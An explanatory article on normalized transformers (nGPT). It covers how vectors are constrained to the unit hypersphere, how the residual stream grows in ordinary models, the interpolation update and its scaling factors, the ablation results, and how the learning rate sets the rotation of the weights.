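# Normalized transformers on the unit hypersphere: how they are built, how much faster they train, and whether they are easier to interpret

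## The residual stream and the role of vector length

The normalized transformer, or nGPT, is a language model design in which every internal state has the same length. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA introduced it in *nGPT* (2024). Like any transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, it represents each piece of text as a vector, which is a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. In an ordinary transformer, both the length and the direction of an arrow can change as the text passes through the network. In nGPT, every arrow has length one, so all the tips lie on a sphere of radius one, called the unit hypersphere, and the network can store information only in the arrows' directions. The researchers reported that nGPT needs 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than an ordinary transformer to reach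 the same accuracy, depending on the length of the training texts. They also argued that the spherical form gives useful insight into the network's internals.

### From tokens to predictions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary, and it starts by looking up the embedding of every token in the text. These embeddings are the starting values of a running state that has one vector per token and passes through every layer of the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this state the residual stream, and many papers call it the hidden state. Each vector has d entries, where d ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

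Each layer of the network contains two blocks. The attention block moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. In most current models, both blocks change the stream in the same way, by addition:

h ← h + block(RMSNorm(h))

Here h is the stream and RMSNorm is a rescaling step, explained below. Each block only adds to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel. A block reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by adding a vector, while the stream itself does no processing.

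After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a second table of learned vectors, the output embeddings, again one per token. Each comparison gives a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. In the example, it would be 0.41 if the first token was correct and 2.41 if the third was. Training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps to reduce this loss.

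### Length, direction and normalization

The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1 and the same direction. Any nonzero vector can be written this way, as its length times a unit vector in the same direction.

One way to compare two vectors is to take their dot product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives 12 + 12 = 24. The dot product equals the first norm times the second norm times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so dividing it by both norms gives the cosine, known as the cosine similarity. In this example it is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right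 angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Replacing (4, 3) with (40, 30) increases the dot product tenfold to 240, but the cosine similarity stays at 0.96.

A logit is the dot product of the final state and an output embedding. In an ordinary transformer, a token can get a high logit because its embedding points the same way as the state or because its embedding is long. Loshchilov and colleagues say they chose their design partly because the dot product can misjudge how similar two tokens are when embedding norms are unconstrained.

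Ordinary transformers control vector length only at certain points. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which sets its norm to √d, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. With all gains at one, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13). LayerNorm, the older operation, also subtracts the mean of the entries first and usually adds a learned shift at the end. In the update above, RMSNorm normalizes only the copy of the stream that enters the block and leaves the length of the stream itself unchanged.

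The first transformers, in 2017, instead normalized the stream itself after every addition, an arrangement known as post-norm. According to *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), post-norm controls the scale of the stream but can weaken the gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights, whereas normalizing only the block's input (pre-norm) makes training easier but lets the stream grow without bound. Post-norm did not constrain the weights, and it did not fix the stream's length exactly, because a learned gain and shift followed each normalization.

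### Why the length grows with depth

Growth follows from addition. If a block adds a vector u to the stream h, the new squared norm is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

When u is at right angles to h, the middle term is zero and the stream still gets longer. It gets shorter only if u points against h strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh the last. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a long run of updates is unlikely to do this consistently in a high-dimensional space. Block outputs often point partly in the stream's direction, because each block computes its output from the stream.

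*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter et al., 2025) analyzes the simplest case, in which each layer adds an independent random vector of length one with no preferred direction. The dot products between different contributions average to zero, so the expected squared norm after L layers is the sum of the squared lengths, which is L, and the norm is about √L. The next layer needs an output of about that length to be able to overwrite what is already there. An output of length one at right angles to the stream turns it by 45 degrees after the first layer, but by less than 6 degrees after a hundred layers, when the stream's norm is about 10.

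Real models depart from this case, mostly toward faster growth. If contributions all point roughly the same way, the norm grows in proportion to L rather than √L. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) gives growth in proportion to L for pre-norm models. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the norm rises by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to nearly a fivefold increase between layers 5 and 41. Contributions of constant length cannot produce steady percentage growth. If each layer's update were at right angles to the stream, it would have to be about 30% as long as the stream, so updates would have to lengthen with every layer.

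Training evidently tends to make the norm of the residual stream grow with depth, though the norm decreases in some of the open models from the research group EleutherAI. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the norms of the matrices that write to the stream grow at a rate similar to the stream's own, while the norms of those that read from it stay constant. Franke and colleagues suspect that the growth in the models they trained comes instead from the learned gains in the normalization at each block's input. Why training favors growth is not known. One suggestion is that a block cannot easily subtract an old component exactly, because it receives only a normalized copy of the stream, and that adding longer vectors is an easier way to reduce the old component's influence.

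As the residual stream grows, later blocks need longer outputs to change it by the same proportion. Most training runs use weight decay, which discourages the large weights needed for long outputs by shrinking every affected weight slightly at each step. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the stream and the block outputs in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on ten grade-school mathematics problems. The stream grew rapidly and the block outputs grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the outputs held steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and recovered only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected the predictions for later tokens, although those layers still mattered for the current token.

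Small late updates could reflect a useful division of labor rather than a defect, with early layers gathering information and late ones refining the prediction. Figliolia and Millidge grant this but argue that the architecture itself wastes depth. They built a model in which a layer's influence does not depend on the stream's norm, and it outperformed ordinary transformers by a margin that widened as models got deeper. Norms in the ordinary models reached up to 120 times those in the new design. The Kimi Team replaced plain addition with a learned weighting over earlier outputs, and one version matched the loss of a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. Both designs change more than the length of the stream, so neither result isolates the effect of its growth, but both are evidence that the growth hurts performance.

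Length also varies from token to token, and a block cannot adjust for this because its input is normalized. Suppose two tokens have streams that point the same way, one with norm 4 and the other with norm 30. The MLP block receives the same input for both and returns the same output. If that output has length 3 and is at right angles to the stream, it turns the first stream by 37 degrees and the second by 6. Figliolia and Millidge observe that a block can therefore match the stream's scale only on average across tokens.

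### What length means for reading a model

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal states to work out what it computes. Much of their work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a feature, such as the sentiment of a sentence, as a direction in the stream. Researchers measure how strongly the feature is present by taking the dot product of the stream with a unit vector in that direction. The hypothesis suits the architecture, since blocks and logits also depend on the stream through dot products. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can also split any such measurement into contributions from the embedding and each earlier block.

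A changing norm makes these measurements hard to compare across layers. Suppose a feature measures 5 at an early layer, where the stream has norm 10, and 5 again at a late layer, where the norm is 50. The next block receives a normalized copy of the stream, and the cosine similarity between stream and feature has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. This can happen without any block changing the feature, because the norm also grows when blocks write in other directions. Comparisons between tokens at the same layer are less affected, to the extent that norms within a layer are similar, as *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports for eighteen models.

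Csordás and colleagues compare a block's output with the residual stream using cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. A positive value suggests that the block strengthens features already present, a value near zero that it writes new ones, and a negative value that it erases existing ones. They caution that models probably pack more features into the stream than it has dimensions, so features overlap, and that if a block erases and writes at once, the cosine similarity will show only the erasing.

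Dividing out a vector's length is harmless only if the length carries no useful information. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested this on Pythia-410M, a small open model that uses LayerNorm. They moved each state in its middle layers by a fixed distance, either by rotating it in a random direction or by stretching or shrinking it. For a small move, rotation raised the loss about 43 times as much as rescaling did. But changing the length did more harm on a test of subject-verb agreement, where a larger move cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1% when it changed the length and only to 87.9% when it changed the direction. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, the result for loss also reversed, with small changes of length doing roughly five times more damage than rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization explains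 the difference between the models, though the models differ in other ways as well.

In a pre-norm model, the length of the residual vector h can matter even though blocks receive normalized inputs, because it sets the weight of the accumulated state relative to later blocks' outputs. Doubling h leaves the next block's input practically unchanged but halves the size of that block's output relative to h. nGPT replaces this implicit weight with an explicit one. It moves the state a learned fraction of the way toward each block's output, then rescales the state to length one.

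Fixing vector lengths raises the question of whether a model learns faster and, if so, by how much and which part of the constraint is responsible. It also raises the question of whether the model is easier to interpret. Fixed lengths put all states on one scale, which should make directions and updates easier to compare, but the directions may still not mean anything to a human reader.

nGPT drew on several earlier lines of work. In face recognition, *SphereFace* (2017) trained networks to tell faces apart by angle on a hypersphere, with a margin between identities. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, found that representations tend to do better on later tasks when similar items lie close together on the sphere and the whole set spreads evenly over it. Loshchilov (2023), in *Weight Norm Control*,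 turned to the weights. He noted that weight decay pulls their norm toward zero, and proposed pulling it toward a chosen target instead. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters this gave a validation loss of 2.884, against 2.902 for ordinary weight decay that ended at the same norm.

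## Building the forward pass of a normalized transformer

To turn an ordinary transformer into nGPT, Loshchilov and colleagues change the forward pass, the computation that turns input tokens into logits. They remove every RMSNorm or LayerNorm, rescale the weight vectors to length one, and normalize the output of each block. Instead of adding that output to the hidden state, they move the hidden state part of the way toward it. These changes confine many internal quantities to a narrow range, so they also add learned scaling factors that restore magnitude where a component requires larger values. The factors add few parameters, increasing the total in one model from 468.2 million to 468.4 million.

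### Which vectors have length one

The removed layers include the final one, which in an ordinary transformer rescales the stream before the model compares it with the output embeddings. nGPT can do without them because its stream has length one from the start, when the model looks up a unit-length embedding, and returns to length one after every update. The only normalization left is

Norm(x) = x / ‖x‖

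Unlike RMSNorm, this operation has no learned gains.

The next change is to normalize the weights. Each block multiplies vectors by weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of learned numbers. One side of every matrix has size d, the dimension of the stream, so the matrix is a collection of vectors with d entries each. After every training step, the training code divides each of these vectors by its length.

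| Matrix | Role | Unit vectors |
|---|---|---|
| E_input, E_output | Input and output embeddings | One per token in the vocabulary |
| W_q, W_k, W_v | Compute attention's queries, keys and values from the stream | One per entry of each query, key or value |
| W_o | Writes attention's result to the stream | One per entry of the combined attention output |
| W_u, W_ν | Compute the MLP's hidden values from the stream | Two per hidden unit, one in each matrix |
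| W_oMLP | Writes the MLP's result to the stream | One per hidden unit |

A matrix that reads from the stream takes the dot product of h with each of its vectors. Since both have length one, every result is a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. A matrix that writes to the stream outputs a weighted sum of its vectors, with weights that the block has computed. Each hidden unit of the MLP therefore writes along a vector of fixed length, so training cannot increase the unit's influence by making that vector longer.

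These vectors can be rows or columns, depending on how a program stores the matrix. The attention code in the open-source training library OLMo-core (*Source code for olmo_core.nn.attention*) normalizes the query, key and value matrices along their last axis and the output matrix along its first, because those are the axes of size d. Using the same axis for all four would constrain the wrong vectors in at least one matrix.

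Several vectors inside the blocks keep a variable length, including attention's values and the MLP's hidden layer. A block's raw output can therefore have any length, and nGPT normalizes it before use:

h_A = Norm(ATTN(h))

h_M = Norm(MLP(h))

ATTN and MLP stand for the two blocks. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) point out in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* that some ordinary transformers also normalize the outputs of their blocks rather than the inputs. Unlike nGPT, these transformers still add the result to a stream of unconstrained length.

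### Moving the state toward a block's output

In place of addition, nGPT applies

h ← Norm(h + α_A ⊙ (h_A − h))

after attention, and

h ← Norm(h + α_M ⊙ (h_M − h))

after the MLP. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The difference h_A − h is an arrow from the current state to the block's output. The step size α_A sets how far along this arrow the state moves before Norm returns it to the sphere. At α = 0 the state stays where it is, and at α = 1 the block's output replaces it.

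Each layer has its own α_A and α_M, which are vectors of d nonnegative numbers, so the step can be larger in some dimensions than in others. In the original recipe, every entry starts at 0.05, on the order of one divided by the number of layers. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, start from 0.1, and Shigida and colleagues make the starting value inversely proportional to depth. Training then raises the layer averages to roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

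A two-dimensional example shows the rule at work. Let the state be h = (1, 0), the block's output (0, 1) and α = 0.25 in both entries. Then

h + α(h_block − h) = (1, 0) + 0.25 · (−1, 1) = (0.75, 0.25)

This vector has length √(0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.791. Dividing by that length gives (0.949, 0.316), so the state has turned by 18.4 degrees toward the block's output. Plain addition would have given (1, 1), which has length 1.41 and is a turn of 45 degrees.

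The state and the output were 90 degrees apart, and a quarter of 90 is 22.5, not 18.4. The rule that turns a vector by exactly the fraction α of the angle is spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. For unit vectors a and b at an angle θ,

SLERP(a, b; α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) / sin θ] a + [sin(αθ) / sin θ] b

*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that the result has length one and lies at exactly α times the angle from a. In the example, the result is (0.924, 0.383). nGPT uses linear interpolation (LERP), which moves in a straight line through the inside of the sphere, and Norm then returns the point to the surface. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026), a paper on image and text search, explains that both rules trace the same arc and differ only in how far along it a given weight moves the point.

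How much they differ depends on the angle. If all entries of α are equal, nGPT turns the state by an angle φ with

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

With α = 0.25 and an output 30 degrees from the state, nGPT turns the state by 7.4 degrees and SLERP turns it by 7.5. When the output is 150 degrees away, nGPT turns the state by 13.2 degrees and SLERP by 37.5. If the output points exactly opposite to the state, nGPT leaves the state unchanged for any α below 0.5, and SLERP is undefined because there is no unique shortest arc between opposite points.

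*Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (Deschenaux and Gulcehre, 2026) reuses the nGPT update in a model that generates text by gradually rotating random vectors into token embeddings. It describes the update as an approximation of SLERP for small step sizes. As the step shrinks, the absolute difference between the two rules vanishes, but the proportional difference remains unless the state and the output are already close. When they are at a right angle and α = 0.05, the nGPT update turns the state by 3.0 degrees, while SLERP turns it by 4.5.

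In practice the choice hardly affects accuracy. Loshchilov and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on about 52 billion tokens with each rule. SLERP lowered the validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) by 0.08% and lengthened each training step by about 10%, from 0.657 to 0.726 seconds. The effect is probably small partly because α is learned, so training can adjust it to compensate for the difference between the rules. In the two-dimensional example, α = 0.293 would give the full 22.5 degrees. The correction can't be exact for every token, because a layer applies the same α whatever the angle between a token's state and the block's output.

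With a separate α for each dimension, the update can also leave the arc. Entries with a large α move most of the way to the block's output while others barely change, and the state ends up at a point that no single α could reach. Loshchilov and colleagues identify SLERP as the proper way to combine two points on the sphere when the step size is a single number, so it describes this design only loosely.

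Because nGPT normalizes the block's output before applying α, α measures how strongly the block affects the state. ReZero, an earlier design, also has a learned multiplier for each block's output, h ← h + α · block(h), but its α alone doesn't determine the block's effect, because doubling α and halving the block's output weights leaves the network unchanged. In nGPT, normalization removes any such rescaling of the weights, so it cannot offset a change in α. NormFormer, another earlier design, normalizes attention's output but lets the residual stream grow, so a multiplier of the same size has less effect in later layers.

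The forward pass takes the absolute value of α, but Loshchilov and colleagues got practically the same results without that restriction. They explain that training can flip the signs of both an entry of α and the output weights behind it, so that the two flips cancel. In fact, the flips cancel only partly, because α also multiplies the old state. An entry of −0.25 keeps 1.25 times the old value before normalization, whereas 0.25 keeps 0.75 times. Their experiments still support the view that the restriction matters little in practice, and a nonnegative α is easier to read as a step toward the block's output.

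### Restoring magnitude in attention

Limiting dot products to the range from −1 to 1 causes problems wherever a nonlinear function follows, because functions such as the softmax behave differently at different scales. This first happens in attention, which runs in several parallel heads. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each with d_k entries, and scores an earlier token by the dot product of its key with the current token's query. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head returns the weighted sum of the values.

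nGPT normalizes the queries and keys and multiplies each entry by a learned factor:

q ← Norm(q) ⊙ s_qk

k ← Norm(k) ⊙ s_qk

The attention weights are then softmax(√d_k · q·k), taken over the current and earlier tokens. Queries and keys need this extra normalization, known as QK normalization, to have a fixed length. With unit-length weight vectors, each entry of a query is a cosine, but the query as a whole need not have length one.

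A normalized transformer multiplies the attention scores by √d_k, whereas an ordinary transformer divides them by it. If the entries of the query and key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, and dividing by √d_k brings it back to 1. The dot product of random unit vectors has variance 1/d_k, so it must be multiplied by √d_k to reach a variance of 1. Both model sizes in the study have d_k = 64, which makes the factor 8. If a query matches one of 1,000 keys perfectly and is at right angles to the other 999, the matching token gets 0.3% of the attention with raw scores of 1 and 0, and 75% with scaled scores of 8 and 0.

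The factor s_qk starts at 1 and lets a head's attention become sharper or more diffuse than this default. Because it has one value per entry, the head can also weight some entries more heavily than others. Queries and keys can share one vector because their factors are multiplied together in the dot product, though OLMo-core keeps separate factors for the two.

OLMo-core also applies the scaling factors at a different point. Most current models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of entries in its queries and keys, a method called RoPE (rotary position embedding). Loshchilov and colleagues normalize and scale after this rotation, whereas OLMo-core scales before it. Rotation preserves length, so normalizing before or after it gives the same result, but the order of scaling and rotation matters. RoPE makes an attention score depend on position only through the distance between two tokens,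 and scaling after the rotation preserves that property only if both entries of each rotated pair have the same factor.

### Restoring magnitude in the MLP and the logits

The MLP computes two numbers for each of its hidden units, u and ν, and multiplies u by a nonlinear function of ν. In the original nGPT this function is SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1. For large positive x, SiLU returns roughly x, and for large negative x it returns roughly zero, so ν acts as a gate that lets u through or blocks it. Engineers call the combination SwiGLU. With scaling factors, the MLP block becomes

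u = s_u ⊙ (W_u h)

ν = √d · s_ν ⊙ (W_ν h)

MLP(h) = W_oMLP (u ⊙ SiLU(ν))

The fixed factor √d compensates for the cosines between vectors in many dimensions, which are usually tiny. For random vectors, the mean absolute cosine is √(2/π)/√d, or about 0.798/√d, which is 0.025 when d = 1,024. Near zero, SiLU(x) is almost the straight line x/2, so it returns 0.0127 for 0.025 and −0.0123 for −0.025. Without the factor, the gate would scale positive and negative inputs nearly equally, and the MLP would lose much of its ability to compute nonlinear functions of ν. Multiplying by √d = 32 raises the typical input to 0.8 in magnitude, where SiLU returns 0.55 for the positive value and −0.25 for the negative one.

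The learned s_ν, which starts at 1, adjusts this further. Large values make SiLU behave like an on-off gate, and small ones make it nearly linear. The factor s_u matters only through differences between hidden units, because Norm removes any scaling common to all of u from the block's output. A unit with a larger s_u contributes more to the sum, which restores some of the freedom lost by fixing the length of the output vectors.

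Other nonlinear components need similar treatment. Loshchilov and Ginsburg extended nGPT to a hybrid model with Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers. Mamba-2 layers process text through a running summary instead of attention. Mixture-of-experts layers contain many small MLPs and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The inputs to the Mamba-2 activation and to the router each get a learned multiplier that starts at 0.5√d. For both multipliers, a single number worked about as well as a vector.

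Their hybrid follows an existing architecture and uses squared ReLU in place of SwiGLU. Squared ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and squares positive ones. Multiplying its input by a positive factor does not change which units are active, so a correction like √d is less critical, though the output scales with the square of the factor. The pair also tested SwiGLU in the normalized hybrid, where it lowered the training loss by 0.42% at 1 billion parameters and 0.99% at 30 billion, but made training up to 5% slower. They recommend SwiGLU as the default for nGPT.

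The logits need the largest correction. Each one is the cosine between the final state and a unit-length output embedding. Even if the correct token had a cosine of 1 and every other token in a vocabulary of 32,000 had −1, the softmax would give the correct token a probability of only 0.02%. The loss could never fall below 8.4, when guessing uniformly already gives 10.4 and the trained models reach about 2.25. nGPT therefore multiplies the logits by a learned scale:

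z = s_z ⊙ (E_output h)

The vector s_z has one entry per vocabulary token, and each entry starts at 1. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the entries' mean reached 60.8, and it keeps growing in longer training runs. At a scale of 60.8, a token whose cosine with the state is 0.2 gets a probability of about 86% if every other token's cosine is 0.

These factors have to travel very different distances during training, from 1 to about 60 for s_z but only from 1 to about 1.5 for s_qk. nGPT controls their speed by storing each factor in different units from those in which the forward pass uses it:

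factor used = stored value × s_init / s_scale

The stored value starts at s_scale, so the factor starts at s_init. Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, changes each stored number by about the learning rate, almost regardless of gradient size. Dividing by a small s_scale therefore makes the factor change faster. For s_z the defaults are s_init = 1 and s_scale = 1/√d, so with d = 1,024 the factor changes by 32 times as much as the stored value.

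In tests of other settings, the choice mattered most for s_z. With s_scale = 1, the logit scale reached a mean of only 23.6 and the loss was 3.12% higher. Starting s_z at 32, with the same absolute speed as the default, gave a final mean of 63.6, close to the default's 60.8, but the loss was still 1.66% higher. Speed alone therefore doesn't explain the results. The loss in the second test was probably higher because a high starting scale makes predictions confident before the model has learned anything. Most settings worked for s_qk, and a starting value of 0.33 even lowered the loss by 0.33%. The only bad setting was a starting value of 0.05 with slow movement, which left the attention weights too even and raised the loss by 1.94%.

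### The forward pass as an optimizer

Loshchilov and colleagues also propose a way of understanding the whole computation. Gradient descent, the standard method for minimizing a function f, repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient, the direction in which f rises fastest:

x ← x − η ∇f(x)

Here η is the learning rate. If g = h − h_block plays the part of the gradient, the nGPT update before normalization has the same form:

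h ← h − α ⊙ g

Using a separate α for each dimension amounts to multiplying the gradient by a diagonal matrix. Quasi-Newton methods also multiply the gradient by a matrix, but theirs approximates the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, so they take longer steps where the function is flat. This is why Loshchilov and Ginsburg describe the network as a variable-metric optimizer and call α the eigen learning rate, from the German word for "own". In this view, each layer takes two optimization steps, one for attention and one for the MLP. They illustrate this with the text "Life is". The state for the last word moves toward attention's output, then toward the MLP's, and after many layers ends up near the embedding of "beautiful".

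Norm also has a counterpart in Riemannian optimization, which is optimization on a curved surface. These methods usually take a straight step that leaves the surface slightly, then return to it using a rule called a retraction. On the sphere, dividing by the length is a retraction that picks the nearest point on the surface. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) builds new normalization layers from this retraction and from another called the Cayley retraction.

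A textbook Riemannian method would first remove the part of the gradient that points straight into or out of the sphere, leaving

g_proj = (h · h_block) h − h_block

In the earlier example, the state and the output are at right angles, so g_proj is −(0, 1). The step leads to (1, 0.25), which normalizes to (0.970, 0.243), a turn of 14.0 degrees instead of 18.4. Following the curve of the sphere for the same distance would give 14.3 degrees, so the retraction introduces little error here. Loshchilov and colleagues found that the dot-product term had a negligible effect in their experiments and left it out. As with SLERP, a single learned α can compensate for most of the difference, because both versions move the state along the same arc.

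The correspondence is exact for the form of the update, but calling h − h_block a gradient is an analogy. It does equal the gradient of half the squared distance between h and the block's output, with the output held fixed. On the sphere, this function equals one minus the cosine similarity. Each update therefore descends a function, but that function measures only how far the state is from the point the block has just computed, and a step toward any other target would descend a function of the same kind. The next block computes a new output, which changes the function.

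For the forward pass to optimize the prediction, the direction from h to h_block would have to be one that at least roughly lowers the prediction loss. The architecture doesn't ensure this. Blocks compute their outputs from learned weights, without differentiating any function of h, and α is learned in training rather than computed from second derivatives. Training improves the prediction made from the final state, but it doesn't require every earlier step to bring the state closer to a good prediction.

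Loshchilov and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that transformers implicitly perform gradient descent, and they say that nGPT demonstrates explicitly how this happens. They show that the update can take the form of an optimizer's step, but not that its direction comes from an objective. Loshchilov and Ginsburg write more cautiously that next-token prediction can be viewed as an optimization process on the sphere. This view has been useful for design because it motivates separate step sizes and a return to the sphere after every step. As a description of what a trained network does, it is a hypothesis that needs to be tested by experiment.

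### Which parts a builder can simplify

The original design has six kinds of learned factor: α_A, α_M, s_qk, s_u, s_ν and s_z. To find out how many matter, Loshchilov and colleagues trained variants of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, each on about 52 billion tokens in sequences of 1,000 tokens. Some variants replaced a vector with one learned number, and others fixed a factor at 1. The table shows the change in validation loss relative to the full design, along with the average accuracy on five standard language tasks.

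| Variant | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 2.252 | 54.44% |
| One learned number for s_qk | +0.22% | 54.05% |
| One learned number each for s_u and s_ν | +0.07% | 54.23% |
| One learned number for s_z | +0.20% | 53.69% |
| One learned number each for α_A and α_M | +0.22% | 54.86% |
| One learned number for every factor | +0.62% | 53.61% |
| s_qk fixed at 1 | +0.11% | 54.17% |
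| s_u and s_ν fixed at 1 | +0.05% | 55.51% |
| s_qk, s_u and s_ν fixed at 1 | +0.20% | 53.63% |
| s_qk, s_u and s_ν fixed at 1, one learned number for s_z | +0.40% | 53.37% |

None of these changes hurts performance much. The last variant has no learned factors except the step sizes and a single number that sets how sharp the predictions are, and its loss is only about 0.009 higher. Loshchilov and colleagues point out that such a model would be easier to interpret. The fixed √d_k and √d corrections remain in all these variants, so the results show only that the default scale is nearly good enough, not that attention and the MLP can work without rescaling. When s_u and s_ν instead started at 1/√d and changed slowly, they stayed near 0.03, which almost cancelled the √d correction, and the loss rose by 0.92%.

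Differences of around 0.1% in the table are too small to rank the variants. For example, fixing s_qk at 1 did less harm than learning a single number for it, although the learned number could have stayed at 1. Accuracy does not follow loss closely either, since the variant with the highest accuracy has slightly higher loss than the full design. The table also gives only one result per variant. It still supports the broad conclusion that the vectors are a refinement, at least for a model of this size trained on short sequences.

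Tests on short sequences can be misleading about the effect of QK normalization. Removing it shortened each training step by 12%, from 0.657 to 0.576 seconds, while loss rose by only 0.12% and average accuracy increased slightly to 54.71%. In the first version of their paper, Loshchilov and colleagues concluded that models performed equally well with and without it, so builders could drop it to save time. Questions from two reviewers then led them to test how the models handle texts longer than any they had seen in training.

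Tests on longer sequences used PG19, a collection of books, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on sequences of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The ordinary transformer's perplexity rose sharply beyond its training length, while nGPT's stayed stable without the adjustments to RoPE that engineers often make for long texts. Without QK normalization, nGPT did noticeably worse on long sequences, though still much better than the ordinary transformer, which also had no QK normalization. Builders who expect long inputs therefore have a reason to accept the slower training step.

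Removing QK normalization also makes the attention scores smaller. With random unit-length weights, each entry of a query has a mean square of 1/d, so a query with d_k entries has a length of about √(d_k/d). For d_k = 64 and d = 1,024, that is 0.25 instead of 1. The keys shrink by the same factor, so the scores at the start of training are about sixteen times smaller than with QK normalization, unless the builder increases the softmax factor or starts s_qk at about 4.

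Loshchilov and colleagues attribute nGPT's stability on long texts partly to QK normalization, which bounds the dot product of query and key. They also point to the ordinary transformer's attention matrices, many of which are close to losing rank, meaning that their vectors nearly lie in a space of fewer dimensions and the head can distinguish less of its input. They connect this to other researchers' finding that weight decay pushes attention layers toward low rank, since the ordinary model used weight decay and nGPT did not. The explanation is plausible, but their ablations include neither an ordinary transformer without weight decay nor an nGPT with it, so they cannot separate the effect of weight decay from that of the fixed-length state.

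## Training a normalized transformer

The forward pass of nGPT assumes that every weight vector has length one, but an ordinary training step changes the vectors' lengths. The training loop therefore needs one extra operation. In each step, the training code runs the model on a batch of text, computes the gradient g of the loss for every weight, and updates the weights with Adam:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

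v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of recent gradients and v a running average of their squares, both kept separately for each entry. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, β₁ and β₂ are constants a little below 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The code then divides each weight vector by its length:

w ← w / ‖w‖

Shigida and colleagues do this at the start of each step rather than the end, which makes no practical difference. The scale of the random starting weights doesn't matter either, because normalization overwrites it.

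Loshchilov and colleagues dropped weight decay, which would have had almost no effect. With a learning rate of 0.001 and their baseline's weight decay of 0.1, it would have shrunk each vector by 0.01% per step, and normalization would have immediately undone the shrinkage. They also dropped warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually from zero at the start of training. Their ordinary transformer used 2,000 warmup steps. In both models the learning rate fell to zero along a cosine curve, and the value it fell from was the only setting they tuned for each.

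### Why the learning rate sets an angle

A weight vector of fixed length can change only in direction. A step of length δ perpendicular to a weight vector w rotates it by an angle of arctan(δ/‖w‖). In nGPT, ‖w‖ is always 1, so the angle depends only on δ.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, estimate the length of an Adam step for the case in which noise dominates the gradients, so that successive gradients are nearly independent. For a vector with d entries it is about

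η √(d (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

With η = 0.001, d = 1,024 and β₁ = 0.9, this gives 0.0073, so a unit vector turns by 0.42 degrees per step. If successive gradients agree perfectly, every entry moves by the full learning rate and the vector turns by 1.8 degrees. The learning rate therefore determines the angle to within a factor of about four, depending on how consistent the gradients are.

In an ordinary transformer, the angle also depends on the vector's length, which changes during training. Gradient steps tend to lengthen the vector, and weight decay shortens it. For weights whose length does not affect the network's output, Kosson and colleagues show that the two effects balance at a length of about √(ηd/2λ), where λ is the weight decay. With the same numbers and λ = 0.1, the length is 2.3 and the vector turns by 0.19 degrees per step. Halving the learning rate halves the angle in nGPT but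 reduces it only by a factor of 1.4 in an ordinary transformer, because the vector also settles at a shorter length.

The balance takes thousands of steps to establish, and until then the angle a vector turns per step depends on its starting length. Loshchilov and colleagues initialize most of their baseline's matrices with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives a vector of 1,024 entries a length of 0.64. By the same estimate, this vector would turn by 0.66 degrees per step at the full learning rate, more than three times as fast as it should once balance is reached. Warmup slows this early rotation. Kosson and colleagues found that controlling the rotation directly greatly reduces the need for warmup, which helps to explain why the original nGPT could train without it.

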